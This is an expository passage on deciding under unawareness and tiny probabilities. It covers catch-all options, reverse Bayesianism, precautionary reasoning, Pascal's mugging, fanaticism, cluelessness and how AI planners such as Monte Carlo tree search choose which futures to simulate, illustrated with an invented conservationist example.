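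One group saw the full diagram and put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three branches 39% in total, so the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. A third group saw a diagram without the branches for the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. They should have put 61.1% under "all other problems", but they put 22.7%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches.

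Most of the missing probability went to the branches that remained. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% in the first group to 43.2% in the second. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people may have moved the missing causes to other branches instead of forgetting them. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter may put it under "battery" if no other branch seems to fit.

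*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains the results as part of a wider pattern, in which people judge a possibility to be more likely when someone spells out its parts. On this account, the first group's estimates might be too high for the branches that the diagram spelled out, so they are not a reliable standard for the other groups. All of these explanations imply that the probability people give to "everything else" depends on how much of it someone has named. An agent should therefore try to name some of the outcomes in the catch-all before estimating its probability.

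### Adding a possibility

When an agent adds a possibility to her list and gives it some probability, she has to lower the total probability of the others. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of the old possibilities should keep the same ratios to one another.

Suppose the conservationist had considered only cold and ants, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a colleague then suggested a virus. If she gives the virus 0.2, she divides the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so cold gets 0.48 and ants get 0.32. If she later rules out the virus, ordinary Bayesian updating returns cold and ants to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the virus.

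Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can reasonably break the rule. Suppose you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely compared with friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities has changed.

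The philosopher Anna Mahtani's coin example makes the problem easy to calculate. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and "lion" 0.5 each. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you think one coin in ten does:

| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not considered |
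| After, for a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After, if heads and lion keep their ratio | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

The last row is wrong, because a different picture on the tails side doesn't make heads less likely.

A defender of the rule could say that the agent in these cases first becomes aware of a possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step. They conclude that there is no general rule for which beliefs an agent should hold fixed, though keeping the ratios is reasonable when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

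The agent can ask which old entries the new entry's probability should come from. For Stonehenge, all of it comes from "lion". If the virus kills moths only in winter, and the conservationist would have blamed those deaths on the cold, then the virus's 0.2 should come entirely from cold, leaving 0.4 for cold and 0.4 for ants.

### Expecting to be surprised

People can often tell that they have probably missed a possibility, even when they can't say what it is. Steele and Stefánsson name two warning signs, novelty and complexity. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed, and even its proponents admit that they can't predict all its effects.

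A policymaker can add a column for "something I haven't thought of" to her decision table. Suppose the listed states have a total probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the extra column. If geoengineering is worth 30 on average across the listed states and −400 in the extra column, it scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−400) = −13. If doing nothing scores 0, she should do nothing, even though geoengineering is better in every state she can describe. She might base the −400 on how earlier surprises from major new technologies turned out.

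If she gives the extra column a probability of 0.1 and still refuses geoengineering, she must think surprises would be worth less than −270 on average. The extra column can change the decision only if surprises would affect the options differently. For example, someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone, because it would make all the pensions equally worthless.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule for these probabilities, called Awareness Reflection. If an agent expects only to become more aware, her present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose you give sunny weather a probability of 0.4, cloudy weather 0.4 and any other weather 0.2. If you think you are equally likely to give the other kinds 0.1 or 0.5 once you learn what they are, you should already give them the average, 0.3.

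Someone who breaks this rule could accept a series of bets that each seem fair to her but together guarantee a loss. The rule doesn't apply if she expects something, such as a drug, to distort her judgement, or if she has no idea what her later probabilities might be. The rule constrains only the average of her possible later probabilities, so she can follow it and still expect to break reverse Bayesianism when she learns what she missed.

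### Models that the evidence never contradicts

An agent may discover from the results of its actions that its model left something out. Halpern and colleagues study when this happens, starting with an often-told story about colonial India. In the story, a British governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras to collect it, many escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before.

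In their version, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Each unit costs the governor 2 points, and paying the bounty costs 1:

| | Snakes predicted | Utility predicted | Snakes in fact | Utility in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The governor is certain of a model that leaves out breeding, so he offers the bounty and gets −5 instead of −1. He can't update with Bayes' rule, because his model gave this result a probability of zero and he would have to divide zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent fallback beliefs, which it adopts when it observes something it had thought impossible. The governor's fallback is the true model, so he withdraws the bounty.

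He was lucky that his preferred action exposed his mistake. In another example, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. Each sunrise confirms their model. Skipping one prayer would reveal their mistake, but they expect that to be disastrous and to teach them nothing. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs.

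If there is no randomness and the true model is among those the agent could come to believe, the agent always ends up in a steady state, though it may be one like the tribe's. The agent gets there because each change of belief rules out at least one model, and there are only finitely many models.

When outcomes are random, an agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it can go left or right, and each choice gives a reward of 1 or nothing. One of its models predicts a reward 75% of the time on the right and 50% on the left, and the other predicts the reverse. In fact, both sides give a reward 50% of the time. While the agent goes right, it is rewarded half the time, as the second model predicts, so it eventually switches to left. The same thing then happens on the left, and it keeps switching forever. No single result contradicts either model, because both allow for a reward or nothing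 on each side.

This agent could still notice that something is wrong. Whatever probabilities it gives the two models, it expects its preferred choice to win at least 62.5% of the time, but that choice wins only 50% of the time. A long run of results below what every model predicted is a reason to look for a new model.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It gives each action *a* a probability ξ(*a*) of producing something that none of its models can explain, and it gives such a surprise a value *v*\*. The value of an action is then

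ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (value according to the agent's models)

The second value includes the benefit to later choices of anything the agent might learn. Suppose *v*\* is 50 and the conservationist could try a fungus that is worth 10 according to her models but has an even chance of surprising her. The fungus scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30. If her other options can't surprise her, the fungus scores higher than uprooting (20) but lower than release (67). An action that might surprise her is therefore attractive mainly when the familiar ones are poor.

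The agent still has to use its best guesses for ξ and *v*\*, since the formula gives no method for finding them. The formula also uses the same *v*\* for every action. This is hard to justify in the conservationist's case, since a surprise from a nationwide release could do much more damage than a surprise from a trial on one island.

### Situations a learning agent has never met

A machine that learns by trial and error needs a rule for what to do when it reaches a situation it didn't anticipate. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows all its actions but only some of the situations it might reach. The agent's standard learning method estimates how much reward it can still earn from each situation it knows about, so it has no estimate to use when it reaches any other.

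One solution is to give a new situation the average of the estimates for the known ones, then revise that figure with experience. If three known situations have estimates of 2, 4 and 9, a new one starts at 5.

The learning method relies on estimates that are at least as high as the true values, so that the agent doesn't give up on anything good too early. To use the average as that estimate, Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown situation is truly worth more than the average known one. They call this the homeland condition, comparing the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet. If the condition is false and a new situation is worth 12, an agent that first estimates its value at 5 may neglect it.

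Given this condition, they prove a limit on the agent's total loss compared with an agent that acts perfectly from the start. The agent learns over *T* episodes of *H* steps each, with *S* situations and *A* actions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss is at most

√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

The original method is given every situation in advance, and its limit on the total loss has only the first two terms, so the last term is the extra allowance for unknown situations. The total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Once *T* is large, quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the limit on the average loss.

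The proof concerns an agent that returns to the same starting point after every episode. Each time this agent treats a new situation as average when it is really worth nothing, it loses at most the rest of that episode. An agent that can't start again has to think more about possible surprises before it acts.

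## Deciding which remote possibilities to set aside

An agent that takes surprises seriously soon has too many to consider, because almost any action could lead to almost anything. The conservationist has already heard that the moths might carry a blight that destroys the country's harvests, and made-up numbers for that possibility were enough to rank release below uprooting. She would like to set aside the blight and still consider the danger to native plants, but she needs a reason that doesn't just reflect what she already wanted to do.

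### Why "it could happen" settles nothing

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article about the nanotechnology debate, Hansson (2005) calls this kind of reasoning a "mere possibility argument". In the negative version, A can lead to B, which would be bad, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, so somebody should do A. Neither version includes evidence about how likely B is.

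The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough not to act. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. He should listen, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. The argument is much weaker when someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, while pulling the trigger has no comparable possible benefit.

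People can invent as many of these arguments as they like. As Hansson points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), any new medicine could have lethal side effects nobody predicted, terrorists could find a use for any new device, and almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in war. An agent has heard only a small sample of the possible arguments, and that sample will also be biased if one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

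It is impossible to consistently treat most predictions about technology as reasonable until someone disproves them. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, whom Hansson quotes, suggest this policy because people once thought aeroplanes and telephones impossible. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all other water on Earth and kill everything. Chemists soon showed that it didn't exist. But some other laboratory chemical could conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer, and banning new chemicals for that reason would also end the development of new medicines.

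### Testing a possibility for symmetry

Hansson's procedure for these arguments is to look for possibilities that point the other way, then ask whether science can refute any of the possibilities or make them more precise. To test the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, researchers compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and found no difference in how common autism was. Nobody has found a plausible mechanism either. The vaccine could still conceivably cause autism in some child, but it is just as conceivable that strawberry ice cream does, or that the vaccine protects against autism.

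Hansson then applies two tests. The test of alternative effects asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. One argument against nanotechnology is that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. The same robots could also gather intelligence, which might prevent attacks if countries that know more about each other are less likely to go to war. An opponent could answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and a supporter could reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson doesn't settle this dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides state their assumptions.

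The test of alternative causes is whether something at least as bad could just as plausibly happen if nobody took the action. For example, some critics feared a "nano divide", a growing inequality between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Any useful new technology could have this effect, including whatever governments would fund instead of nanotechnology, and the world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine. So the nano divide is a poor reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular, though it may be a good reason to worry about how new technologies spread. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology. Until someone can outline how either would do it, this hope is a reason to support research in general.

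The danger from the visitor's pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger has no possible benefit comparable to the value of his life, and putting the pistol down poses no similar danger. The danger of blight fails the second test because uprooting the cacti could also spread a crop disease, which workers could carry from farm to farm on their boots. The danger to native plants passes, because an insect that eats one plant may well eat its relatives, while people with spades can leave the native plants alone.

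The tests have a weakness. In a footnote, Hansson allows the opposing possibility to count as equally plausible when nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible. An agent who can't tell two chances apart hasn't shown that they are equal, though the rule is fair in a debate where neither side has evidence. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016), a guide for people who analyse policy decisions, accordingly treats symmetry arguments as weak and preliminary, useful for building a fuller argument that will replace them.

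### Which possibilities deserve more attention

Some possibilities survive both tests and still lack probabilities. Hansson suggests three signs that such a possibility is serious: the action is novel, its effects have no limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system in balance. The conservationist's release has all three. No one has put this moth in this ecosystem before, the moths will breed and spread, and she can't get them back. A chemical used on one field might be just as new, but it would stay roughly where she sprayed it.

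These signs pick out cases where experience is a poor guide and a mistake would be hard to contain, but they don't measure how likely the harm is. They can also go out of date. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference in February 1975 agreed on safeguards, and the experiments resumed. Hansson complains that 44 years later, activists and some ethicists were still describing genetic modification as a technology with largely unknown effects. He gives a similar example from medicine. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever donating blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it, which made donors scarcer and added to discrimination.

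An agent who takes a precaution against a poorly understood danger should also decide what evidence would make her drop the precaution. The conservationist could postpone a national release until the moths have lived on the trial island for two summers, and write down beforehand how much damage to native plants would be too much.

### What would be defensible afterwards

The last step leads to a choice. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, asks the agent to imagine that one of the possible courses of events has happened and to judge her decision from that later time. She should look for an option that would be morally acceptable whichever course of events she imagines.

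In hypothetical retrospection, the agent judges her choice by what she knew when she made it and by the values she has now. This differs from trying to avoid regret, since someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, even though he made the right decision. The agent can also defend her choice by pointing to what might have happened but didn't. If a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and there is never a fire, he can still say he was right, because there might have been one. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can answer that a fire was unlikely and that the money had other uses.

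Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson recommends finding, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. When every option is unacceptable in some future, the agent should take the one whose worst case is least unacceptable. Let *f*(*a*,*v*) be the degree to which option *a* violates moral requirements when the agent looks back from viewpoint *v*, with 0 for no violation. The agent finds the maximum of *f*(*a*,*v*) for each option and picks the option with the lowest maximum.

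The conservationist might score her options like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | The moth attacks native plants | The moth kills only the pear | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere now | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Try one island first | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep uprooting | 0 | 4 | 4 |

She should try the moth on the island first. If it turns out to be safe, the trial will have lost her some time, while uprooting alone would have lost her a good deal of farmland. Either loss would be easier to defend than a national release that ruined the native plants when she could have run a trial.

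*f* is supposed to take probabilities into account, although the rule appears to ignore them. The owner without sprinklers gets a low score because he could reasonably think a fire unlikely. Hansson gives no formula for this, so two people with the same facts can fill in the table differently. A person who scores every disaster harshly will refuse anything that could conceivably go wrong.

Hansson prefers this method to expected utility partly because companies almost never defend an accident as an acceptable part of maximising total utility. They apologise or blame someone else. This argument seems weak, since a company has obvious reasons not to offer victims that defence even when it is true. An expected utility maximiser could also give the factory owner's defence of his decision. The method's main benefit is that it directs the agent's attention to the worst case for the option she likes,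 which she might otherwise not examine. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) adapts the method for machines and illustrates it with an autonomous library.

### How plausible a threat has to be

Governments often deal with unproven dangers through the precautionary principle, which appears in different forms in many laws and treaties. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) reconstructs it as a rule that the government should apply a remedy if the threatened harm is serious, there is enough evidence to take the threat seriously, and the remedy would prevent or reduce it. The remedy should also be in proportion to the threat and must not do more harm than it prevents.

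The second condition is a plausibility threshold, which lawyers call a *de minimis* requirement because courts don't concern themselves with trifles. Many supporters of the principle add that the worse the harm would be, the less evidence a government needs before it acts. On its own, this would lead to paranoia, since a government would need no evidence at all to act on a sufficiently terrible story. Hopster avoids this by applying the threshold first. Fears that 5G phone networks will damage people's health have no credible scientific basis, so they don't meet the threshold, however many people the networks reach. If there are good scientific grounds to fear a catastrophe from solar geoengineering, that fear meets the threshold, and even limited evidence is then enough to hold the technology back.

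Hopster confines the principle to threats whose probabilities are very uncertain. If an analyst has reliable probabilities, ordinary cost–benefit analysis is clearer. Without them, the analyst must either leave out a possible catastrophe, which could be disastrous, or assign it a precise probability that nobody can support. The philosopher John Broome prefers to give each event a probability as well as we can. Hopster replies that this produces either false precision or no clear recommendation.

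But if an agent knows nothing about an event's probability, she also can't tell whether it is realistic. Hopster therefore accepts that any evidence good enough to meet the threshold could be expressed as a rough probability, perhaps a range as wide as 1% to 18%. He thinks the principle applies when the agent has low confidence in that estimate.

J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson asked how an agent should combine a model's probability with her confidence in the model. Suppose a model gives the collapse of an ice sheet a probability of 0.18, and the model has an even chance of being right. If she multiplies 0.18 by 0.5, she gets 0.09, so the less she trusts the model, the less precaution she takes. Carter and Peterson think less trust should lead to more precaution. Hopster answers that multiplying is correct as long as the outcome stays the same. Doubt about a forecast that the North Sea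 will rise by at most one metre is a reason to prepare for perhaps two metres, but weak evidence for a particular outcome is still a reason to take that outcome less seriously.

His answer is incomplete because it leaves out the second term of Ord and colleagues' formula, which covers the case where the model is wrong. If the ice sheet has a 0.3 chance of collapsing in that case, the total is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is higher than the model's own figure for collapse.

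Betz sorts possibilities into three groups without using numbers: those shown to be consistent with everything the agent knows, those shown to be ruled out by what she knows, and those that someone has described but nobody has shown to be either. The agent can't rule out possibilities in the third group, so they are easy to confuse with those in the first. She can use a run of a computer model to show that a possibility is consistent with what she knows only if there is reason to think the model is adequate.

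How an agent treats the unsorted possibilities can matter as much as the rule she uses to choose. One rule, the Hurwicz criterion, looks only at the best and worst cases:

Value of an option = *β* × (best case) + (1 − *β*) × (worst case)

where *β* is between 0 and 1 and expresses how hopeful she is. Let *β* be 0.5. If the conservationist's worst case for release is that the moth doesn't eat the pear (−10), release scores 45, and uprooting scores 20. If the worst case is that the moth eats native plants (here −200), release scores −50. If she admits the blight, with its supposed loss of 100 million, release scores about −50 million. She has used the same rule throughout and changed only what she counts as possible.

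### Tiny chances of vast value

Sometimes an agent does have a probability for an outcome, and it is tiny but not zero. In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging. He named it after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) made the problem a standard one in philosophy.

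In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He promises to use magic to repay Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is about one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

Pascal would give up much less than 100 happy days by losing his wallet, so he should hand it over. If he lowers his probability to one in 10³⁰, the mugger can raise his offer to 10³² days. The argument uses no infinite values, and Pascal only has to admit that his probability isn't exactly zero.

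A natural reply is to apply the test of alternative effects, since some other magician might reward people who *refuse* to pay muggers. If paying and refusing are equally likely to lead to the reward, the chances cancel and Pascal keeps his wallet, but they have to be very nearly equal. If the wallet is worth one happy day to him, paying is better when it raises the probability of the reward by more than one in 10¹⁸. The mugger's word is poor evidence, but it is hard to be confident that it raises the probability by less than that.

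The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead that bigger promises should be less credible, because few people can be in a position to decide what happens to a vast number of others. If Pascal's probability for an offer of *N* days is never more than 0.01/*N*, the expected gain is never more than 0.01 days, whatever the mugger offers. However, an agent who reasons this way finds it very hard to learn that the stakes really are enormous. For 10¹⁸ days, she starts from a probability of one in 10²⁰. To reach even odds, she needs evidence about 10²⁰ times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and people rarely treat even what they see for themselves as evidence that strong.

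Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that the size of a prize can outweigh any finite drop in its probability. Hayden Wilkinson argues for it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria. She can instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making possible an enormous number of blissful lives in the far future. According to fanaticism, the research is the better choice if the number of lives is large enough.

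Wilkinson grants that this sounds wrong and argues that the alternatives are worse. The simplest alternative is to bound utilities, so that more of a good thing always helps but the total never exceeds some limit. For example, let the utility of *V* happy lives be

*U*(*V*) = 1000 × *V*/(*V* + 1000)

which approaches 1,000 and never reaches it. A one in 10¹⁶ chance of any prize whatsoever is now worth less than 10⁻¹³, so the mugger gets nothing.

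This causes a problem near the top of the scale. A guarantee of a million lives has a utility of 999.001, while a 99.9% chance of any larger number, with a 0.1% chance of none, has a utility below 999. The agent would therefore choose the guaranteed million over a 99.9% chance of a trillion trillion lives.

It also makes her choices depend on people she can't affect. Suppose nobody else exists and she can create 1,000 happy lives for certain or take a 20% chance of creating 10,000. The first is worth 500 and the second about 182. But if a million happy people have already lived, the first adds about 0.0010 and the second about 0.0020 on average, so she should take the gamble. She would have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. Wilkinson argues that if she is uncertain about the distant past, she may know that she would prefer the gamble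 whatever she found out, and still prefer the safe option now.

Unbounded expected utility has problems too, because it can't always rank an agent's options. The St Petersburg game yields a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If a fanatic thinks that every one of her options has some chance of leading to such a game, they all have infinite expected utility, and she needs a further rule to rank them.

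### Ignoring small probabilities

The other common response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed a limit of one in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day, which such a man doesn't worry about. Nicholas Smith defends the approach in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He argues that every practical activity allows some tolerance, so a rational agent needn't consider every outcome, however improbable, just as a carpenter needn't measure a table to infinitely many decimal places. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends a personal threshold of about one in two quadrillion and argues that we can't rely on long-run averages because each of us has only one life.

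An agent can use a probability threshold to ignore the mugger, but which outcomes it excludes depends on how she describes them. Suppose she ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and a factory will release a poison that is certain to kill one person within a year. If she lists death in each second of the year as a separate outcome, and all are equally likely, each has a probability of about one in 31.5 million. She then ignores every one of them, even though the death is certain. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson use this problem in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), where they argue that principles for ignoring small probabilities either tell people to ignore risks they shouldn't or are unusable by people with ordinary limits on time and information.

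An agent could treat deaths at different seconds as the same outcome and give them one entry if they were equally bad. But dying sooner is slightly worse, so a rule that merges only equally bad outcomes would leave all 31.5 million entries separate. To merge similar outcomes instead, the agent would have to specify how similar they must be.

Petra Kosonen has examined a better repair, called tail discounting. The agent ranks all of an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability. With a limit of one in a million, the agent would drop the worst millionth of the distribution. In the poison case, that is about 32 of the 31.5 million seconds, so almost all of the probability of death stays in the calculation. Splitting an outcome more finely makes no difference, because the pieces stay next to one another in the ranking.

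Tail discounting doesn't help when the risks come from separate decisions. If each run of a factory process has a one in two million chance of killing someone, the factory may ignore the risk every time. After two million runs, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected to neglecting small probabilities. Smith replied by questioning whether the infinite decisions involved are legitimate, and added that the supposedly bad implication is acceptable anyway.

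For finite cases, the obvious reply is to apply the threshold to the whole policy of running the process, but the agent then needs to know how large a policy to consider. She might include everything she will do this year or over her life, or everything all factories like hers will do. The more decisions she groups together, the fewer risks she can ignore, and if she includes everyone's decisions, the threshold lets her ignore very few risks.

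An estimate may also put a risk below the threshold when the actual risk is above it. An influential American study in 1975 predicted one damaged reactor core for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. According to figures in Hansson (2016), *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, there had been ten in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in every 1,500. A regulator who relied on the 1975 estimate and ignored risks below one in 10,000 per reactor-year would have ignored a risk well above that threshold.

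### A cost for every view

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every view about tiny probabilities has problems. In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. That seems a good trade, since you get ten times as much life for a very small extra risk. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but you will almost certainly die tonight, because the chance of getting those years is about 2 in 10²².

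There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call views like this reckless. They recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something better.
- Refuse at some point. Views like this are timid. At some stage you turn down a prize of any size at all in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
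- Say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. Then "better than" isn't transitive, and someone could lead you round in a circle, charging a small fee for each step.

Fanaticism is reckless. Bounded utilities are timid, and so is a threshold of one in a million. Under that threshold, you would refuse the 13,809th trade, which lowers your chance from just above one in a million to just below it, no matter how much more life the devil offers.

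The result doesn't show which drawback is the least serious. Timidity with a very low threshold probably does the least damage in ordinary life, since few real decisions depend on chances near one in a quadrillion. But the threshold does need to be that low, because sensible people rightly wear seat belts and buy smoke alarms against risks that may be around one in a million on any one day. The conservationist can leave out the blight without relying on a threshold, because she has no evidence that release makes it any more likely than uprooting does. She would have the same reason if someone had put its probability at one in a hundred.

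### When far-off effects cancel

That reason needs care. Let *V* be the value of some distant event, such as a ruined harvest. The difference it makes to a choice between options *A* and *B* is

(P(event if *A*) − P(event if *B*)) × *V*

The event drops out of the comparison only if the two probabilities are equal, or so close that their difference times the loss is small. With the original figures, release leads uprooting by 67 − 20 = 47. If the loss is 100 million and release makes the blight more likely by one in two million, the blight lowers the value of release by 50 relative to uprooting, and uprooting comes out ahead. To ignore the blight on grounds of symmetry, she needs evidence that the two chances differ by less than one in two million, not just an inability to think of a difference.

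Sometimes a remote possibility can be set aside because the evidence supports an opposite possibility equally well. Suppose a man lets a woman go ahead of him at a crossing. This may change when she meets her partner, and therefore which children she has and who lives centuries from now. One of her descendants could be a tyrant, but a tyrant could equally descend from the children she would have had otherwise, and everything the man knows applies to both cases in the same way. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks he may give the two possibilities equal probability and choose based on the effects he can foresee.

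James Lenman had used cases like this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to attack the view that the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences. In his example, a bandit two thousand years ago spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman doubts that ignorance alone justifies assuming that the good and bad possibilities are equally likely. Greaves's answer is better supported when the agent can point to a real similarity between the options, as at the crossing, than when she has no information.

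Greaves thinks another kind of case is much harder. Saving children's lives in a poor country may change the size of the population, which may affect wages, schools, politics and the environment for generations. We have specific reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The good and bad possibilities don't mirror each other, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

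Broome's answer is to make the best available estimate and use it. Another is to allow a range of probabilities. Suppose the conservationist's evidence allows the far-off effects of release, compared with uprooting, to be worth anything from −300 to +500. Adding the known difference of 47 gives −253 to +547. Under a common rule for such cases, an option is permissible unless another option does better on every probability in the range, so she may choose either. If release then becomes 5 points better, the range becomes −248 to +552 and she may still choose either. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that this kind of reasoning undermines many of effective altruists' charity rankings.

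Defenders of best estimates can say that the conservationist has to act anyway, and that the middle of her range, +100, favours release. Their opponents can reply that the evidence gives her no particular reason to choose the middle. If she had given a little more credit to one speculative story and described the range as −500 to +300, the middle would have been −100 and would have favoured uprooting by 53. The two sides disagree partly about whether a number made up under pressure carries any information. She could test her guesses on some questions, such as next year's rainfall, against results, but she can't do this for effects centuries away.

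In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni extended the problem in a series of essays, *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*. He argues that people are unaware of many of the ways their actions could affect the distant future, so they have no good basis for even a moderately narrow range of estimates. He concludes that trying to weigh all consequences impartially for everyone gives no guidance. His argument raises a problem for the catch-all entry, because if its value could lie anywhere in a huge range for each option, adding it to the table overwhelms the other entries.

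*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, explores how an agent can still choose between options when she is clueless about some of their effects. She sets those effects aside and compares the options by the rest. A donor could then prefer the malaria charity because of the children it saves, without claiming that the effects on later centuries cancel out. But the effects she sets aside may, by her own account, be far larger than the ones she counts. She also has to decide how to divide the effects into those she can judge and those she can't, which raises again some of the problems of how to describe outcomes.

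How much of this applies to the conservationist depends on her goal. If she wants to save farmland and native plants over the next few decades, she can look for evidence about most of what matters to her, and an island trial would provide some. But she would learn very little from the trial if her goal were to do whatever is best for everyone who will ever live.

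## How AI planners choose which futures to simulate

The conservationist can decide what to consider as she goes along. The designer of an AI planner has to turn the same decisions into a procedure, which usually has four steps:

1. Propose some candidate actions.
2. Use a world model to predict what each would lead to.
3. Score the predicted outcomes.
4. Carry out the best action, or the first step of the best sequence, then observe the result and start again.

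Even with a perfect world model, a planner would have too many futures to examine. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps produce ten billion sequences. If the planner keeps only the best three actions at each step, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences remain. A computer that scores a million sequences a second could score all of these in about 0.06 seconds. It could look 20 steps ahead in about an hour, since 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion.

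A planner that keeps only the three highest-ranked actions at each step discards a good action ranked fourth, along with every sequence that contains it. Suppose the best action at each step has a 95% chance of being in the top three, independently of the other steps. The planner then keeps the best sequence of ten actions with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance at each step is 99%, it keeps that sequence about 90% of the time.

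### Tree search guided by a learned policy

Monte Carlo tree search adjusts which actions it simulates as results come in, rather than narrowing the list of actions once at the start. It builds a tree of imagined situations through many short simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation into four phases. The planner follows a selection rule down the tree, adds a new situation at the end, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update the value of every action on the path.

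Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced one of the best-known selection rules, UCT, in 2006. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, UCT adds a bonus to each move's win rate that is larger for moves the planner has rarely tried. A high win rate from a few simulations may be luck, so the bonus leads the planner to return to the alternatives. UCT also tries every move once before repeating any, which wastes time if most moves are bad.

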